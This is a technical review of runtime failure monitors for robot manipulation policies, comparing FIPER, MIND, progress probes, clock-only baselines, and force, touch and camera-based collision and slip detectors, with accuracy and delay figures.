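A window lets old evidence expire, so a hesitation early in the task can't contribute to an alarm at the end. FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present, adds up two scores over the last w policy calls:

η(t) = s(t) + s(t−1) + … + s(t−w+1).

One score measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A small network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network on observations from successful rollouts. The score is the size of the difference between the two outputs, which agree on similar observations but usually differ on unfamiliar ones.

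The other score measures the policy's uncertainty about its next actions. At each call, FIPER samples 30 to 256 action chunks from the policy, sorts the predicted gripper positions into a grid of cells, and computes the entropy of their distribution, which is high when the samples spread over many cells. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the entropy stays low because they fill only a few cells. The distance between the samples would misleadingly suggest high uncertainty, because the two groups lie far apart.

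FIPER raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same call. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They changed object sizes, positions and other conditions to cause failures. In its best configuration, FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC.

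The monitor raises an alarm only when the images are unfamiliar and the action samples disagree, which limits the slow failures it can catch. It can catch an arm that has moved into an unfamiliar pose and has no clear next action. It may miss an arm that repeats the same missed grasp, because the images are familiar and the action samples agree. It may also miss a stall in a familiar pose if the action samples all keep the arm still. Raising an alarm on either signal would catch more of these failures, but in the tests it produced false alarms in 57 to 95% of successful rollouts, depending on the threshold.

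In one simulated task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and in some failures the block got stuck in the wrong orientation. FIPER caught 98% of all failures on this task but raised false alarms in 56% of successful rollouts. The pretzel task included a slower error, in which a rope the researchers had twisted looked normal at first, then slowly moved back after the robot laid it down. FIPER caught all the pretzel failures and raised false alarms in 30% of successes, but the test had only 20 rollouts, and most of the failures came from changes in the rope's starting position.

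Römer and colleagues also compared different kinds of memory for the monitor. When it used only the current reading, it flagged most successful rollouts. A running sum was more accurate in some cases but much slower, and they concluded that it recognized failed rollouts mainly because they were longer.

The windows in FIPER's best configuration were long, however, at 25 and 50 policy calls. Rollouts averaged 47 calls for sorting blocks, 31 for pushing the T and 8 for pushing the chair. A 50-call window discards no readings during a rollout of average length in these tasks, so part of FIPER worked as a running sum. No chair rollout lasted more than 22 calls, so neither window discarded any readings there. Römer and colleagues also chose the window lengths by their results on the test tasks, which makes the reported accuracy somewhat optimistic.

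A long window responds slowly once it has filled with normal readings. Suppose normal readings average 1 and the alarm triggers when the sum of the last 25 calls' readings exceeds 30. A failure that raises readings to 1.5 then takes 11 calls to trigger the alarm, which is 2.75 seconds at one call every 0.25 seconds and 8.8 seconds at one call every 0.8 seconds.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested FIPER's two scores, unfamiliarity and entropy, separately on π0.5. On familiar tasks, unfamiliarity had an AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 79.3% for entropy. On tasks left out of training, unfamiliarity fell to 66.1% while entropy reached 84.3%. A new task makes every image somewhat unfamiliar, whether or not the robot is failing.

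### Early alarms and unusual successes

The choice of threshold changed FIPER's results as much as the choice of memory. Römer and colleagues compared a time-varying conformal band, a constant conformal threshold, and a simpler threshold set separately at each step, which doesn't account for the repeated checks during a rollout.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful rollouts with a false alarm | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
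|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Separate threshold at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

They concluded that conformal thresholds suit detecting failures that have already begun, and that the more sensitive threshold suits early prediction. The first claim is well founded, because weak early evidence can't cross a threshold that nearly all normal rollouts stay below.

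The evidence for prediction is weaker, because the table gives detection times but not lead times. False alarms occurred in 35% of successful rollouts, so some of the early alarms in failed rollouts were probably unrelated to the coming failure.

The conformal thresholds also produced more false alarms than intended. Römer and colleagues averaged results over target false-alarm rates from 1 to 10%, but false alarms occurred in 13 to 16% of successful rollouts. Many test rollouts took place under changed conditions, where the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. The researchers also used the same successful rollouts to train the unfamiliarity score and set the thresholds, which may have made normal scores look lower than they are.

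A time-varying threshold can raise false alarms when a robot works correctly but slowly, retries a step successfully, or does the steps in an unusual order. Römer and colleagues found more false alarms with time-varying thresholds than with a constant one, and suggest a constant threshold when a task can be done correctly in several orders or at several speeds. A loop monitor has to tolerate an occasional successful retry.

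A stalled rollout also tends to outlast the successful ones. If every calibration rollout finished within 40 policy calls, the monitor has no normal scores for comparison at call 41, when the evidence of a stall may be strongest. Park and colleagues supply the missing scores by repeating each successful rollout's final score up to the time limit. The monitor then compares a robot that is still working with robots that have finished, which makes it more sensitive to slow successes as well as to stalls.

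### How long a feature stays on, and how often it switches

Summing a feature's readings over a window discards their order. Suppose a policy has an internal feature that is active when the policy is about to lower the arm. Over ten frames, the feature might read 1111100000 as the arm goes down and then stops as planned, or 1010101010 as the arm hovers over the table and keeps changing direction. Both sequences sum to 5, but the feature switches once in the first and nine times in the second.

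*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses this difference in a monitor called MIND. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the policy's internal activity as a long list of features that are mostly zero at any moment, supplies the signals. MIND keeps features that reliably match a named condition, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". With b(t) equal to 1 when a feature is active and 0 otherwise, it records five numbers per feature:

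- the current value b(t);
- the averages of b over a short, a middle and a long window;
- the switching rate, which is the average of |b(t) − b(t−1)| over a window.

The failure score is a weighted sum of all these numbers. MIND raises an alarm when the score has stayed above the threshold for three consecutive frames, so a single noisy frame can't trigger one. Waiting for the two extra frames delays the alarm by 0.1 seconds if the monitor runs 20 times per second, or by half a second if it runs only once per policy call, every 0.25 seconds.

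The averages are useful for detecting stalls. If the feature for "bowl grasped" is normally active by the middle of the task, its long average stays at zero in a rollout where the arm never picks up the bowl. The switching rate is useful for detecting hesitation and fast loops. A slow loop of repeated grasps switches each feature only a few times per attempt, so detecting it depends on the windows covering several attempts.

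MIND can sometimes detect a pose error before the grasp fails. In one illustrated rollout, the feature for closing the gripper became active while the feature for "gripper near bowl" was still off. This works only if the policy's internal features represent the distance correctly. If they represent a two-centimetre gap as contact, both features activate as usual, and the evidence appears only later, when "bowl grasped" stays off.

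On π0.5 in simulation, MIND caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts. A comparison monitor that used the full internal activity and its running averages caught 95%, with 6% false alarms. The median delay after onset was 10 steps for MIND and 25 for the comparison monitor. Without its memory features (the averages and the switching rate), MIND's AUROC on two groups of OpenVLA tasks fell by 8 to 13 points.

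These delays understate how long stalls go undetected because of how onset is defined. Unless the robot drops an object earlier, onset is the step by which a fixed share of successful rollouts had reached a stage that the failed rollout never reached. Suppose an arm freezes at step 40, and that share of successful rollouts had grasped the bowl by step 100. Onset is then step 100, so an alarm at step 110 counts as a delay of 10 steps, although the arm has been still for 70.

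The researchers also tested a simple time limit, which raises an alarm once a rollout lasts longer than 95% of successful ones. It raised the alarm 49 to 158 steps after onset (2.5 to 7.9 seconds at 20 steps per second), while MIND took 10 to 28 steps (0.5 to 1.4 seconds). MIND therefore relies on more than the length of the rollout.

Results on a real Franka arm with π0.5 were much weaker. On a pot-and-stove task, the AUROC was 70% for the standard version and 84% for the best variant. On a cup-stacking task, it was 60% and 70%. An operator stopped each failing attempt about 2 seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. A monitor that relies on averages over time gets little data in 2 seconds. The best variant still caught 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm, a median of 2 seconds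 before the operator stepped in. In the cup task, it caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first.

### Falling behind schedule

Stalls and loops have in common that the task stops advancing, whatever the arm is doing. A trend-based score measures this directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate progress from the internal activity of π0.5 with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activity plus a constant. They train it on successful demonstrations, where the correct answer follows from the clock. At time t in a demonstration of length T, the share of the task that remains is

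ζ(t) = 1 − t/T,

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. During a rollout, the monitor compares the probe's estimate ζ̂ with the share that would remain at an average pace:

s(t) = ζ̂(t) − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold δ.

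Suppose successful demonstrations take 20 seconds on average and a robot freezes after 8 seconds, with 0.6 of the task remaining. If the probe keeps reading 0.6, the score reaches 0.2 at 12 seconds and passes a threshold of 0.25 just after 13 seconds. The delay is the threshold times the average duration (δ × μ), or 5 seconds. For a 60-second task, the same threshold would give a delay of 15 seconds. If the robot was working faster than average before it froze, the alarm comes later, because the robot must first fall back to the average pace. A slower robot triggers the alarm sooner.

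The same calculation applies to a loop if the probe's estimate stays near the level of the failed step or returns there on each attempt. It doesn't depend on how the robot moves or require the actions to repeat exactly, so progress is a better signal for loops than the size of the actions or the agreement between chunks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 demonstrations of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 rollouts, half of them failures, and on six real tasks. They report an AUROC of 78.8% in simulation and 78% on the real robot, and say the method matches or beats competing monitors, including *SAFE*. In their simulated comparison, however, *SAFE*'s running sum reached 93.0% for whole rollouts on all tasks and 89.6% on tasks left out of training. The paper scores whole rollouts and single moments separately, so these figures may not be comparable with the probe's,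 but the headline results alone do not show that the probe is better. Its clearer benefit is that it needs no failed rollouts, whereas *SAFE* had 300 for training and calibration.

The schedule also makes the score depend on time. If the probe always returned 0.5, the score would still rise steadily from −0.5, and a rollout that ran to the time limit would end with a higher score than one that finished early. A correct but slow robot triggers an alarm for the same reason.

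Some monitors instead assess progress from video. Sentinel, for example, uses a vision-language model. Park and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter model, which took 2.3 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 71.2% on OpenVLA. Hide-and-Seek reached 84.3% and took a thousandth of a second per step. They counted a rollout as failed if the vision-language model classified any frame as a failure, so one wrong answer was enough to cause a false alarm.

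A progress probe can miss a failure when the policy continues with the task anyway. In *SAFE*'s simulated examples, OpenVLA and π0 each missed a grasp and went on to the placing motion with an empty gripper. If the policy's internal activity tracks the motion rather than the object, the probe's estimate keeps falling as it would in a successful run. The probe can also miss a small pose error, because a gripper drifting to the left still approaches the cup on time. The score may stay near zero until the fingers close on nothing, and it rises after that only if the internal activity reflects the miss.

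## Do accumulated scores detect failure or only elapsed time?

Many accumulated scores respond to elapsed time as well as to failure, and many published tests don't separate the two effects. Researchers usually end a successful rollout as soon as the robot completes the task, but let a failed one run to the time limit. Any score that grows with time then ends higher in the failed rollouts, even if it contains no information about the failure.

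Suppose a score is 0.1 at every policy call of every rollout. Successful rollouts end after 40 calls and failed ones after 100, so the running sum ends at 4 in a success and at 10 in a failure. A threshold of 5 catches every failure with no false alarms. If the successful rollouts also ran for 100 calls, all rollouts would trigger the alarm at the same call, and the balanced accuracy would be 50%.

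Instantaneous scores also look more accurate when failed rollouts run longer, though the effect is smaller. If a score crosses its threshold by chance at 0.5% of calls, it raises an alarm in 18% of 40-call rollouts and 39% of 100-call rollouts. If successful rollouts last 40 calls and failed ones last 100, a score that contains no information therefore has a balanced accuracy of 61%.

Length alone can separate failed rollouts from successful ones almost perfectly. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) ran two VLAs in simulation, and all 262 failures lasted until the limit of 220 steps. Counting the action chunks gave an AUROC of 100% in every test. The paper also tested a stall monitor that measures how long the gripper has gone without moving more than a centimetre between policy calls. Its AUROC was 97.9% on whole rollouts but 63.7% on an early window that was the same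 length for all rollouts of a task. Length probably explains much of that drop, but not necessarily all, because an early window also leaves out stalls that begin later.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found the same pattern with OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that predicts action chunks. In 500 simulated rollouts with a distracting mug on the table, successes took about 13 policy calls on average and failures 28. The number of calls alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 99.9%. On only the first five calls of each rollout, four failure monitors had AUROCs between 51 and 60%.

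### A detector that reads only the clock

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with a clock detector that uses no camera images, robot state or actions. Its score is the number of steps so far, and it goes through the same calibration, alarm rule and accuracy measure as the monitor under test. With a constant threshold, the clock detector raises an alarm when a rollout outlasts nearly all the successful calibration rollouts.

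One example comes from recordings of a real robot pushing a chair under a table, which the developers of the monitor Sentinel released. Ten successful calibration rollouts gave the clock a threshold of 22.2 steps. The recorded decisions are four steps apart, so the clock could first raise an alarm at step 24.

| Rollout | Ends at | Clock detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Step 16 | No alarm |
| Failure | Step 48 | Alarm at step 24 |

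The clock is right in both cases, though it uses only elapsed time and no information about the chair. In the full test, the ten successes ended between steps 12 and 24 and the ten failures between steps 40 and 84. The clock caught every failure and raised two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. An alarm set at step 28 would have made no errors.

The best result that any clock can reach follows from the rollout lengths alone:

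highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + D)

Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful rollouts that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the corresponding share of failed rollouts. D is the largest value of F_S(τ) − F_F(τ) over all steps.

A detector that depends only on the step number raises its alarm at one fixed step τ, in exactly the rollouts that last longer than τ. It therefore catches a share 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and raises no alarm in a share F_S(τ) of the successes. The average of these two shares is ½ × [1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)], which is highest at the step where F_S(τ) − F_F(τ) equals D.

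In FIPER's block-sorting task, 52% of the failures ran to the time limit and none of the successes did. D is 0.517, so the ceiling is 75.9%. A clock can reach this ceiling by raising an alarm at the last step, which flags those 52% of failures with no false alarms, but an alarm that late has almost no practical value.

Li, Fan and colleagues calculated the ceiling for 25 sets of rollouts released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE. It was at least 76% in 21 of them, though 13 of those 21 are versions of one simulated task from the Sentinel release and so aren't independent. In the other four sets, most successful rollouts also ran to the limit. In one real-robot set every rollout lasted 50 steps, so the ceiling was 50%. Where the ceiling is high, a monitor's accuracy on those rollouts can't rule out that it relies on length, but this doesn't prove that it does.

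To isolate the cause, the team ran 816 new rollouts of the policy GR00T on four simulated tasks and changed only the stopping rule. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50.0% when every rollout continued to a fixed limit, and 96.5% when the same rollouts stopped at success. The paper acknowledges that the design makes this result nearly certain, because every failure runs to the limit and the threshold comes from the lengths of successes. The experiment still had to establish that the successes end well before the limit.

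### The clock against FIPER

Li, Fan and colleagues also ran FIPER's published code on its five tasks and came within five percentage points of the original results. FIPER adds up image unfamiliarity and action uncertainty over a window of policy calls. They compared it with the clock on two measures, balanced accuracy and time-weighted accuracy. The second gives less credit for late alarms:

- a failed rollout earns 1 − a/(T − 1), where a is the step of the first alarm, counted from zero, and T is the length of the task's longest rollout;
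- a failed rollout without an alarm earns 0;
- a successful rollout earns 1 if it has no alarm and 0 otherwise.

The measure averages the credit within each group and then averages the two results. If the longest rollout has 101 steps, an alarm at step 20 gets a credit of 0.8 and an alarm at step 90 gets 0.1. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 50%.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy, clock |
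|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66.1% | 72.6% | 54.2% | 51.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 73.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Pushing the T | 71.2% | 97.1% | 55.4% | 52.5% |
| Folding the pretzel | 85.0% | 85.0% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| Pushing the chair | 96.9% | 100% | 83.6% | 83.3% |

The clock matches or beats FIPER on four of the five tasks by balanced accuracy. By time-weighted accuracy, the clock is never significantly better than FIPER and is clearly worse on stacking and the pretzel. Time-weighted accuracy rewards early alarms, and FIPER often raises its alarm well before the clock can.

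The large gap on pushing the T comes mainly from FIPER's false alarms, not from late ones. Both detectors caught nearly all the failures there, but FIPER flagged more than half of the successes, while the clock flagged only 6%. In a separate calculation with one fixed calibration level, only 21% of FIPER's alarms in failed rollouts of this task came after the clock would have sounded. The share was 3% on stacking and 70% on pushing the chair. Elapsed time can't explain the alarms that came before the clock's, but they may still be false alarms in rollouts that later failed. This is likely on pushing the T, because FIPER flagged so many successes there.

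The clock did poorly on stacking because it never raised an alarm with the settings that the selection procedure chose. A time limit at the 95% quantile of the lengths of successful calibration rollouts would have caught 99% of the failures, with false alarms in 3.5% of successes. A clock could also slightly beat FIPER on time-weighted accuracy, with 64.6% on stacking and 57.0% on pushing the T, if its alarm step were chosen on the test rollouts themselves.

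Choosing settings on the test rollouts raises FIPER's measured accuracy too. When Li, Fan and colleagues instead chose its window and threshold type on one half of the rollouts and tested it on the other half, its time-weighted accuracy fell by an average of 4 points.

The comparison also depends on how often a monitor checks for failure. On Sentinel's chair recordings, GPT-4o reached a time-weighted accuracy of 74.5% and the clock reached 75.7%. But GPT-4o gave only two verdicts per rollout, and the clock's accuracy dropped to 64.3% when it could raise an alarm only at those same moments. With 20 rollouts, neither difference is statistically reliable.

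### Comparing rollouts at the same step

A fairer comparison tests the monitor at a single step. The researcher keeps only the rollouts still running at that step and compares how often the monitor has raised an alarm by then in those that later fail and those that later succeed. All of these rollouts have the same elapsed time, so the clock gives the same output for each and scores exactly 50%.

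Li, Fan and colleagues did this at a quarter of each task's maximum length. FIPER scored 54.7% on sorting and 60.1% on stacking, both better than chance. On pushing the T it scored 53.3%, which could be due to chance, and it did no better at later steps. On sorting, it reached 63.4% halfway through the task, so its score predicted the outcome better by then. Failures that develop gradually could explain this increase, but so could a difference between the rollouts still running at that point and the original group.

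The paraphrase study shows more directly how evidence can build up. At each policy call, it compared only the rollouts that were still running. A score measuring how much the policy's actions changed when the instruction was reworded had an AUROC of about 60% from the first call to the seventh, while the other scores were no better than chance. A score that compares successive action chunks needs some history. It became informative around the eighth call, and by the twelfth it was among the best, at 70 to 79%. This gain can't come from counting calls, because the rollouts compared at each point had all made the same number. Many of the successful rollouts still running by the twelfth call were unusually slow, so the late figures may not apply to ordinary successes.

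Late comparisons can also have too little data. Li, Fan and colleagues require at least five successes and five failures at the chosen step. In the real chair recordings, only two successful runs were still in progress at a quarter of the maximum length, so they report no result.

*SAFE*'s solution is to cut every rollout to the length of the shortest one in its task. This keeps all the rollouts, but often leaves only their openings. On four FIPER tasks, the shortest rollout covered 16 to 24% of the maximum length. The MIND study, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, shows that such a cut can miss later failures. In two simulated tasks with the policy LingBot-VLA, the researchers scored only the first six or eight camera frames, where length gave an AUROC of 50%. MIND achieved 72% on a task in which the failing arm never reached the bell it had to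 press. It achieved only 58% on a pot-lifting task, because 58 of the 91 failures happened after the robot had grasped the pot, beyond the scored frames.

Even when all rollouts of a task have the same length, elapsed time and task identity can still predict failure if tasks are pooled. Li, Fan and colleagues cut the rollouts in one *SAFE* release to equal lengths within each task, then pooled the ten tasks. Elapsed time alone still had an AUROC of 58.7%, because the tasks differed in both length and failure rate. Task identity alone reached 84.3%. Evaluating each task separately avoids this problem.

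The same release shows how much an instantaneous score can gain from rollout length. Each rollout's score was the highest improbability that the policy assigned to any of its action tokens, the units in which it outputs actions. The AUROC was 88% on full rollouts and 63% after the cut.

A score can still contain information about failure after the correction for elapsed time. For GR00T, a score based on unfamiliar images had an AUROC of 90.5% on whole rollouts and between 68% and 76% when rollouts were compared at the same step, for three different steps. But the robot's joint positions and recent actions are another simple alternative to a camera-based monitor, and they may already contain most of the evidence. In a later test on 1,248 rollouts of two tasks, adding image unfamiliarity to those inputs raised the average AUROC by only 0.35 percentage points, short of the 2-point target set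 in advance. This doesn't show that images are useless for monitoring, because the test used one simple image measure and the actions already depend on what the policy's cameras see.

### When a timeout is good evidence

A monitor is allowed to know what time it is. Li, Fan and colleagues call elapsed time legitimate information, and for a stalled or looping robot it may be the simplest evidence available. Suppose 10% of rollouts fail by running to the time limit, and 95% of the successes finish within 30 seconds. For a rollout still running after 30 seconds, the chance of failure is

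0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%.

A timer has raised the estimate from 10% to 69% without any sensor. This works only if rollouts end when the robot succeeds. A simulator can check for success automatically, but a real robot needs its own check or a person watching. Without one, a robot that has finished the task and is holding still would also trigger the alarm.

Acting on a timeout can also cost less than acting on a more sophisticated monitor. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the cost of stopping the robot at each alarm, resetting the scene and trying again, assuming that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth as much as a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT on altered versions of simulated tasks, the stall monitor caught 88% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. It also stopped 7.25% of the attempts that would have succeeded. At a failure rate of about 14%, it would raise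 roughly 12 correct and 6 false alarms per 100 rollouts.

A correct alarm from the stall monitor saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm threw away a good attempt, a loss of about 1.24 resets. The monitor needed almost 14 correct alarms for each false one to break even. It had fewer, so it did worse than never intervening. A plain time limit at step 168 did about as well as never intervening. The comparison depends on how time is valued, but the stall monitor still did worse than never intervening when the researchers valued a successful attempt at half a reset.

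### Why a timeout gives so little warning

A timeout has to be long enough for most successful rollouts to finish, however early a failure begins. If successes take up to 20 seconds and the arm stalls after 8, a 20-second timeout detects the stall 12 seconds late. If the stall is harmless and the task limit is 60 seconds, the robot still has 40 seconds for another attempt. If the robot instead drops a glass after 8 seconds, the same alarm comes 12 seconds after the glass breaks. Both alarms correctly identify a failed rollout, so they count equally toward balanced accuracy.

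This is why the time limit in the MIND study took much longer to raise an alarm than MIND did. Separate deadlines for each stage would shorten the wait. If the robot has grasped the object by 6 seconds in nearly all successful runs, a gripper that is still empty then can trigger an alarm without waiting for the 20-second limit. But the monitor then has to detect whether the grasp has happened, which a clock alone can't do.

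Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also measured how long a failing rollout could still be rescued. They restored saved moments from 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT rollouts and tried a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released any object it was holding and moved back before the policy continued. In 33 of the failures, the recovery had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% from at least one moment. The last such moment came at a median of step 64. The time limit raised an alarm at step 168, about 100 steps later (5 seconds at 20 steps per second), and the stall monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. By then a reset could still save some time, but this recovery would usually have failed. An alarm at a random step also came too late in about 73% of the failures that the policy could still have recovered from by itself, because the opportunity usually ended early in the rollout.

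## How can a monitor catch collisions, drops and erratic motion in time?

A monitor can detect a collision or a drop as it happens, or predict it beforehand. Detection requires a fast sensor close to the event and can only limit the damage, for instance by stopping an arm before it presses harder. Prediction can prevent the damage, but only if the images, the robot's state or the planned actions already contain signs of the failure.

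### Noticing a collision

A robot arm can detect contact without touch-sensitive skin. Every movement takes a predictable amount of motor effort, and a collision adds effort that the movement itself doesn't explain. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) subtracts one from the other:

s = i − î

Here i is the measured motor current, and î is the current a learned model predicts for the same movement without contact. The signal s stays near zero in free motion and jumps when the arm hits something.

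*Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) uses a momentum observer to detect collisions by comparing the arm's actual momentum with the momentum its motors should produce. Contact on the forearm affects the joints between the base and the forearm but not the wrist beyond it, so the pattern across the joints also shows which part of the arm made contact.

A monitor usually raises an alarm when such a signal crosses a simple threshold. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), thresholds of 12 newtons and 1 newton-metre detected collisions and clamping 9 to 58 milliseconds after contact. In one test, the robot's platform reached 0.9 metres per second before it hit a traffic cone. The force estimates crossed the threshold within 10 milliseconds, during which the platform could travel at most 9 millimetres. The measured force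 peaked at 80 newtons.

An older mobile robot was slower to detect a collision. In *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015), it drove into a 13.6-kilogram dummy at 0.22 metres per second, and the force on its bumper took 105 milliseconds to reach the threshold. At that speed, the robot travels about 2.3 centimetres in 105 milliseconds.

Collision monitors use the current reading or a very short filter because a hard contact changes the measured force by far more than sensor noise does. Suppose a sensor takes 500 readings per second, and a monitor raises an alarm when the average of the last 100 readings rises by 1 newton. A collision that adds 50 newtons triggers the alarm after two readings, or 4 milliseconds. A misaligned part that adds 2 newtons triggers it after 50 readings, or 0.1 seconds. If the monitor instead applies a 12-newton threshold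 to each reading, it detects the collision at the first reading but never detects the misaligned part.

### Noticing a slip

Touch sensors in the fingertips can detect an object that has begun to slide but has not yet fallen. *SlipSense* (2026) takes 240 readings per second. Its delay depended on how fast the object slid:

| Slip speed | Median delay | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance slid in the longest delay |
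|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | 13 ms | 62 ms | 442 ms | 0.9 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 4 ms | 14 ms | 113 ms | 1.1 mm |
| 18 mm/s | 4 ms | 12 ms | 83 ms | 1.5 mm |

A fast slip sharply changes friction and pressure, so a monitor can usually detect it from one or two readings. A drop can also begin with a slow slip, in which the pressure moves gradually across the sensor and detection sometimes takes almost half a second. This delay does little harm because the object has moved less than a millimetre by then.

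The rest of the system can be much slower than the sensor. *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) measured an average detection delay of 20 milliseconds, and the controller took about 10 more to compute a stronger grip. The paper cites 70 milliseconds for the full human reflex. But on the working robot, the data arrived in batches, which raised the total delay to between 100 and 400 milliseconds. An object sliding at 18 millimetres per second moves 2 to 7 millimetres in that time, so it may still be between the fingers.

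The position of the gripper's fingers gives cruder evidence. If the fingers close further during transport, the gripper has probably lost the object. The monitor detects this too late to save the object, but it can stop the policy from continuing with an empty gripper.

### One detector for 14 failures

*Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method on three industrial tasks. One robot plugged in a cable using a diffusion policy, another drove screws by following programmed positions, and a third polished metal while controlling its contact force. Sensors recorded force, position and velocity 500 times per second. The diffusion policy ran at most five times per second, so the monitor received about 100 readings for each policy output.

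The detector is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a short window of sensor readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the window. It learns only from normal runs, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar signals badly. The alarm threshold for each signal is the largest average reconstruction error in any window of a separate set of normal runs.

The researchers produced 14 types of failure, including these:

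| Task | Failure | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | Push on the robot's wrist | 100% | 3 ms |
| Cable | Misaligned plug | 98% | 31 ms |
| Cable | Socket in the wrong place | 78% | 180 ms |
| Screws | Screwdriver misses the hole | 97% | 2 ms |
| Screws | Hole without a thread | 84% | 92 ms |
| Polishing | Push on the robot's wrist | 93% | 182 ms |

A push on the wrist took about 60 times as long to detect during polishing as during the cable task. The push stood out less because normal polishing involves large, changing forces, with a variance of about 28 square newtons compared with 3 in the cable task. The detector could not detect the wrong grade of sandpaper.

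Detecting the misplaced socket required a longer window. The AUROC was 78% with one-second windows, but windows of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds brought it below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

The delays in the table are optimistic, because Grambow and colleagues measured them with thresholds tuned on examples of each failure. For the push during the cable task, a tuned threshold gave an F1 score of 99%, compared with 54% for a threshold set from normal runs alone. The delays also depend on when an operator marked the failure. Some other failures had a measured delay of zero, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent marking.

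### When contact is part of the task

Inserting a plug and lifting an object both require contact, so a monitor can't treat all contact as a collision. If inserting a plug normally takes 15 newtons, a 12-newton collision threshold raises a false alarm at every insertion. A 20-newton threshold for the whole task prevents these alarms but misses an 18-newton collision in free space.

The robot's own motion causes the same difficulty. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) describes a walking robot with an arm. The robot's feet disturb the force estimates when they strike the ground, so a constant threshold has to be high enough that these impacts don't trigger it. While the robot stood still, thresholds that changed with the joint speed or with the recent variation in the force estimate detected collisions an average of 14 milliseconds sooner than a constant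 one.

Grambow and colleagues suggest allowing for the greater variation in force during contact. A monitor could do this by raising its threshold when the robot is about to insert the plug, but the higher threshold would also apply to contact with a person's hand between the plug and the socket. Their detector also raised false alarms when the robot started from a slightly different position.

*Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) notes that model-based collision detectors take extensive modeling and tuning and are sensitive to noise. Some later systems feed the output of a momentum observer into a trained classifier to avoid manual tuning, but learned models still need a well-chosen threshold.

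A monitor that relies only on a camera can miss contact. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that compared wrist-camera images with stored images from normal runs 15 times per second. When the robot had to reach a door handle despite obstructions and other disturbances, adding the monitor and a recovery procedure raised successes from 0 to 15 out of 20. In most of the remaining failures, the robot collided with the handle and the monitor missed it. Blur from the robot's own motion also caused false alarms. The researchers suggest adding force or sound measurements.

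### The cost of waiting for three readings

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for three high readings in a row, as MIND does, but this delays the alarm by two reading intervals. The table compares the effect of this delay for different sources of readings, with an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second.

| Source | Added delay | Distance the arm covers |
|---|---|---|
| Force sensor, 500 readings per second | 4 ms | 1 mm |
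| Touch sensor, 240 readings per second | 8 ms | 2 mm |
| Camera monitor, 15 readings per second | 133 ms | 3.3 cm |
| Policy calls every 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 12.5 cm |
| Policy calls every 0.8 s | 1.6 s | 40 cm |

Waiting for a third reading to confirm a failure adds almost no delay with a force sensor, but with a camera monitor it takes 133 of the 150 milliseconds available when an obstacle is 5 centimetres away. If the monitor takes only one reading per policy call, then at either call interval the arm hits the obstacle before the third reading, and a cup dropped from half a metre has also landed by then.

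Requiring several high readings before raising an alarm prevents more false alarms when the readings are independent. If each normal reading has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, three independent readings all cross it by chance once in a million cases. But a vibration lasting 10 milliseconds covers five readings of a 500-hertz force sensor, which is enough to meet a three-reading requirement. For fast sensors, it is better to specify how long the signal must stay high than how many readings must be high.

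Requiring three readings in a row also changes which failures a score can detect. In the earlier example of a 100-step rollout with independent scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, a single reading needs a threshold of 3.28 standard deviations. If three in a row must cross, the threshold can fall to about 1.4. The monitor then detects a lasting shift of 0.5 in about 34% of rollouts instead of 19%, but a spike that lasts one step can no longer trigger an alarm by itself, however large it is.

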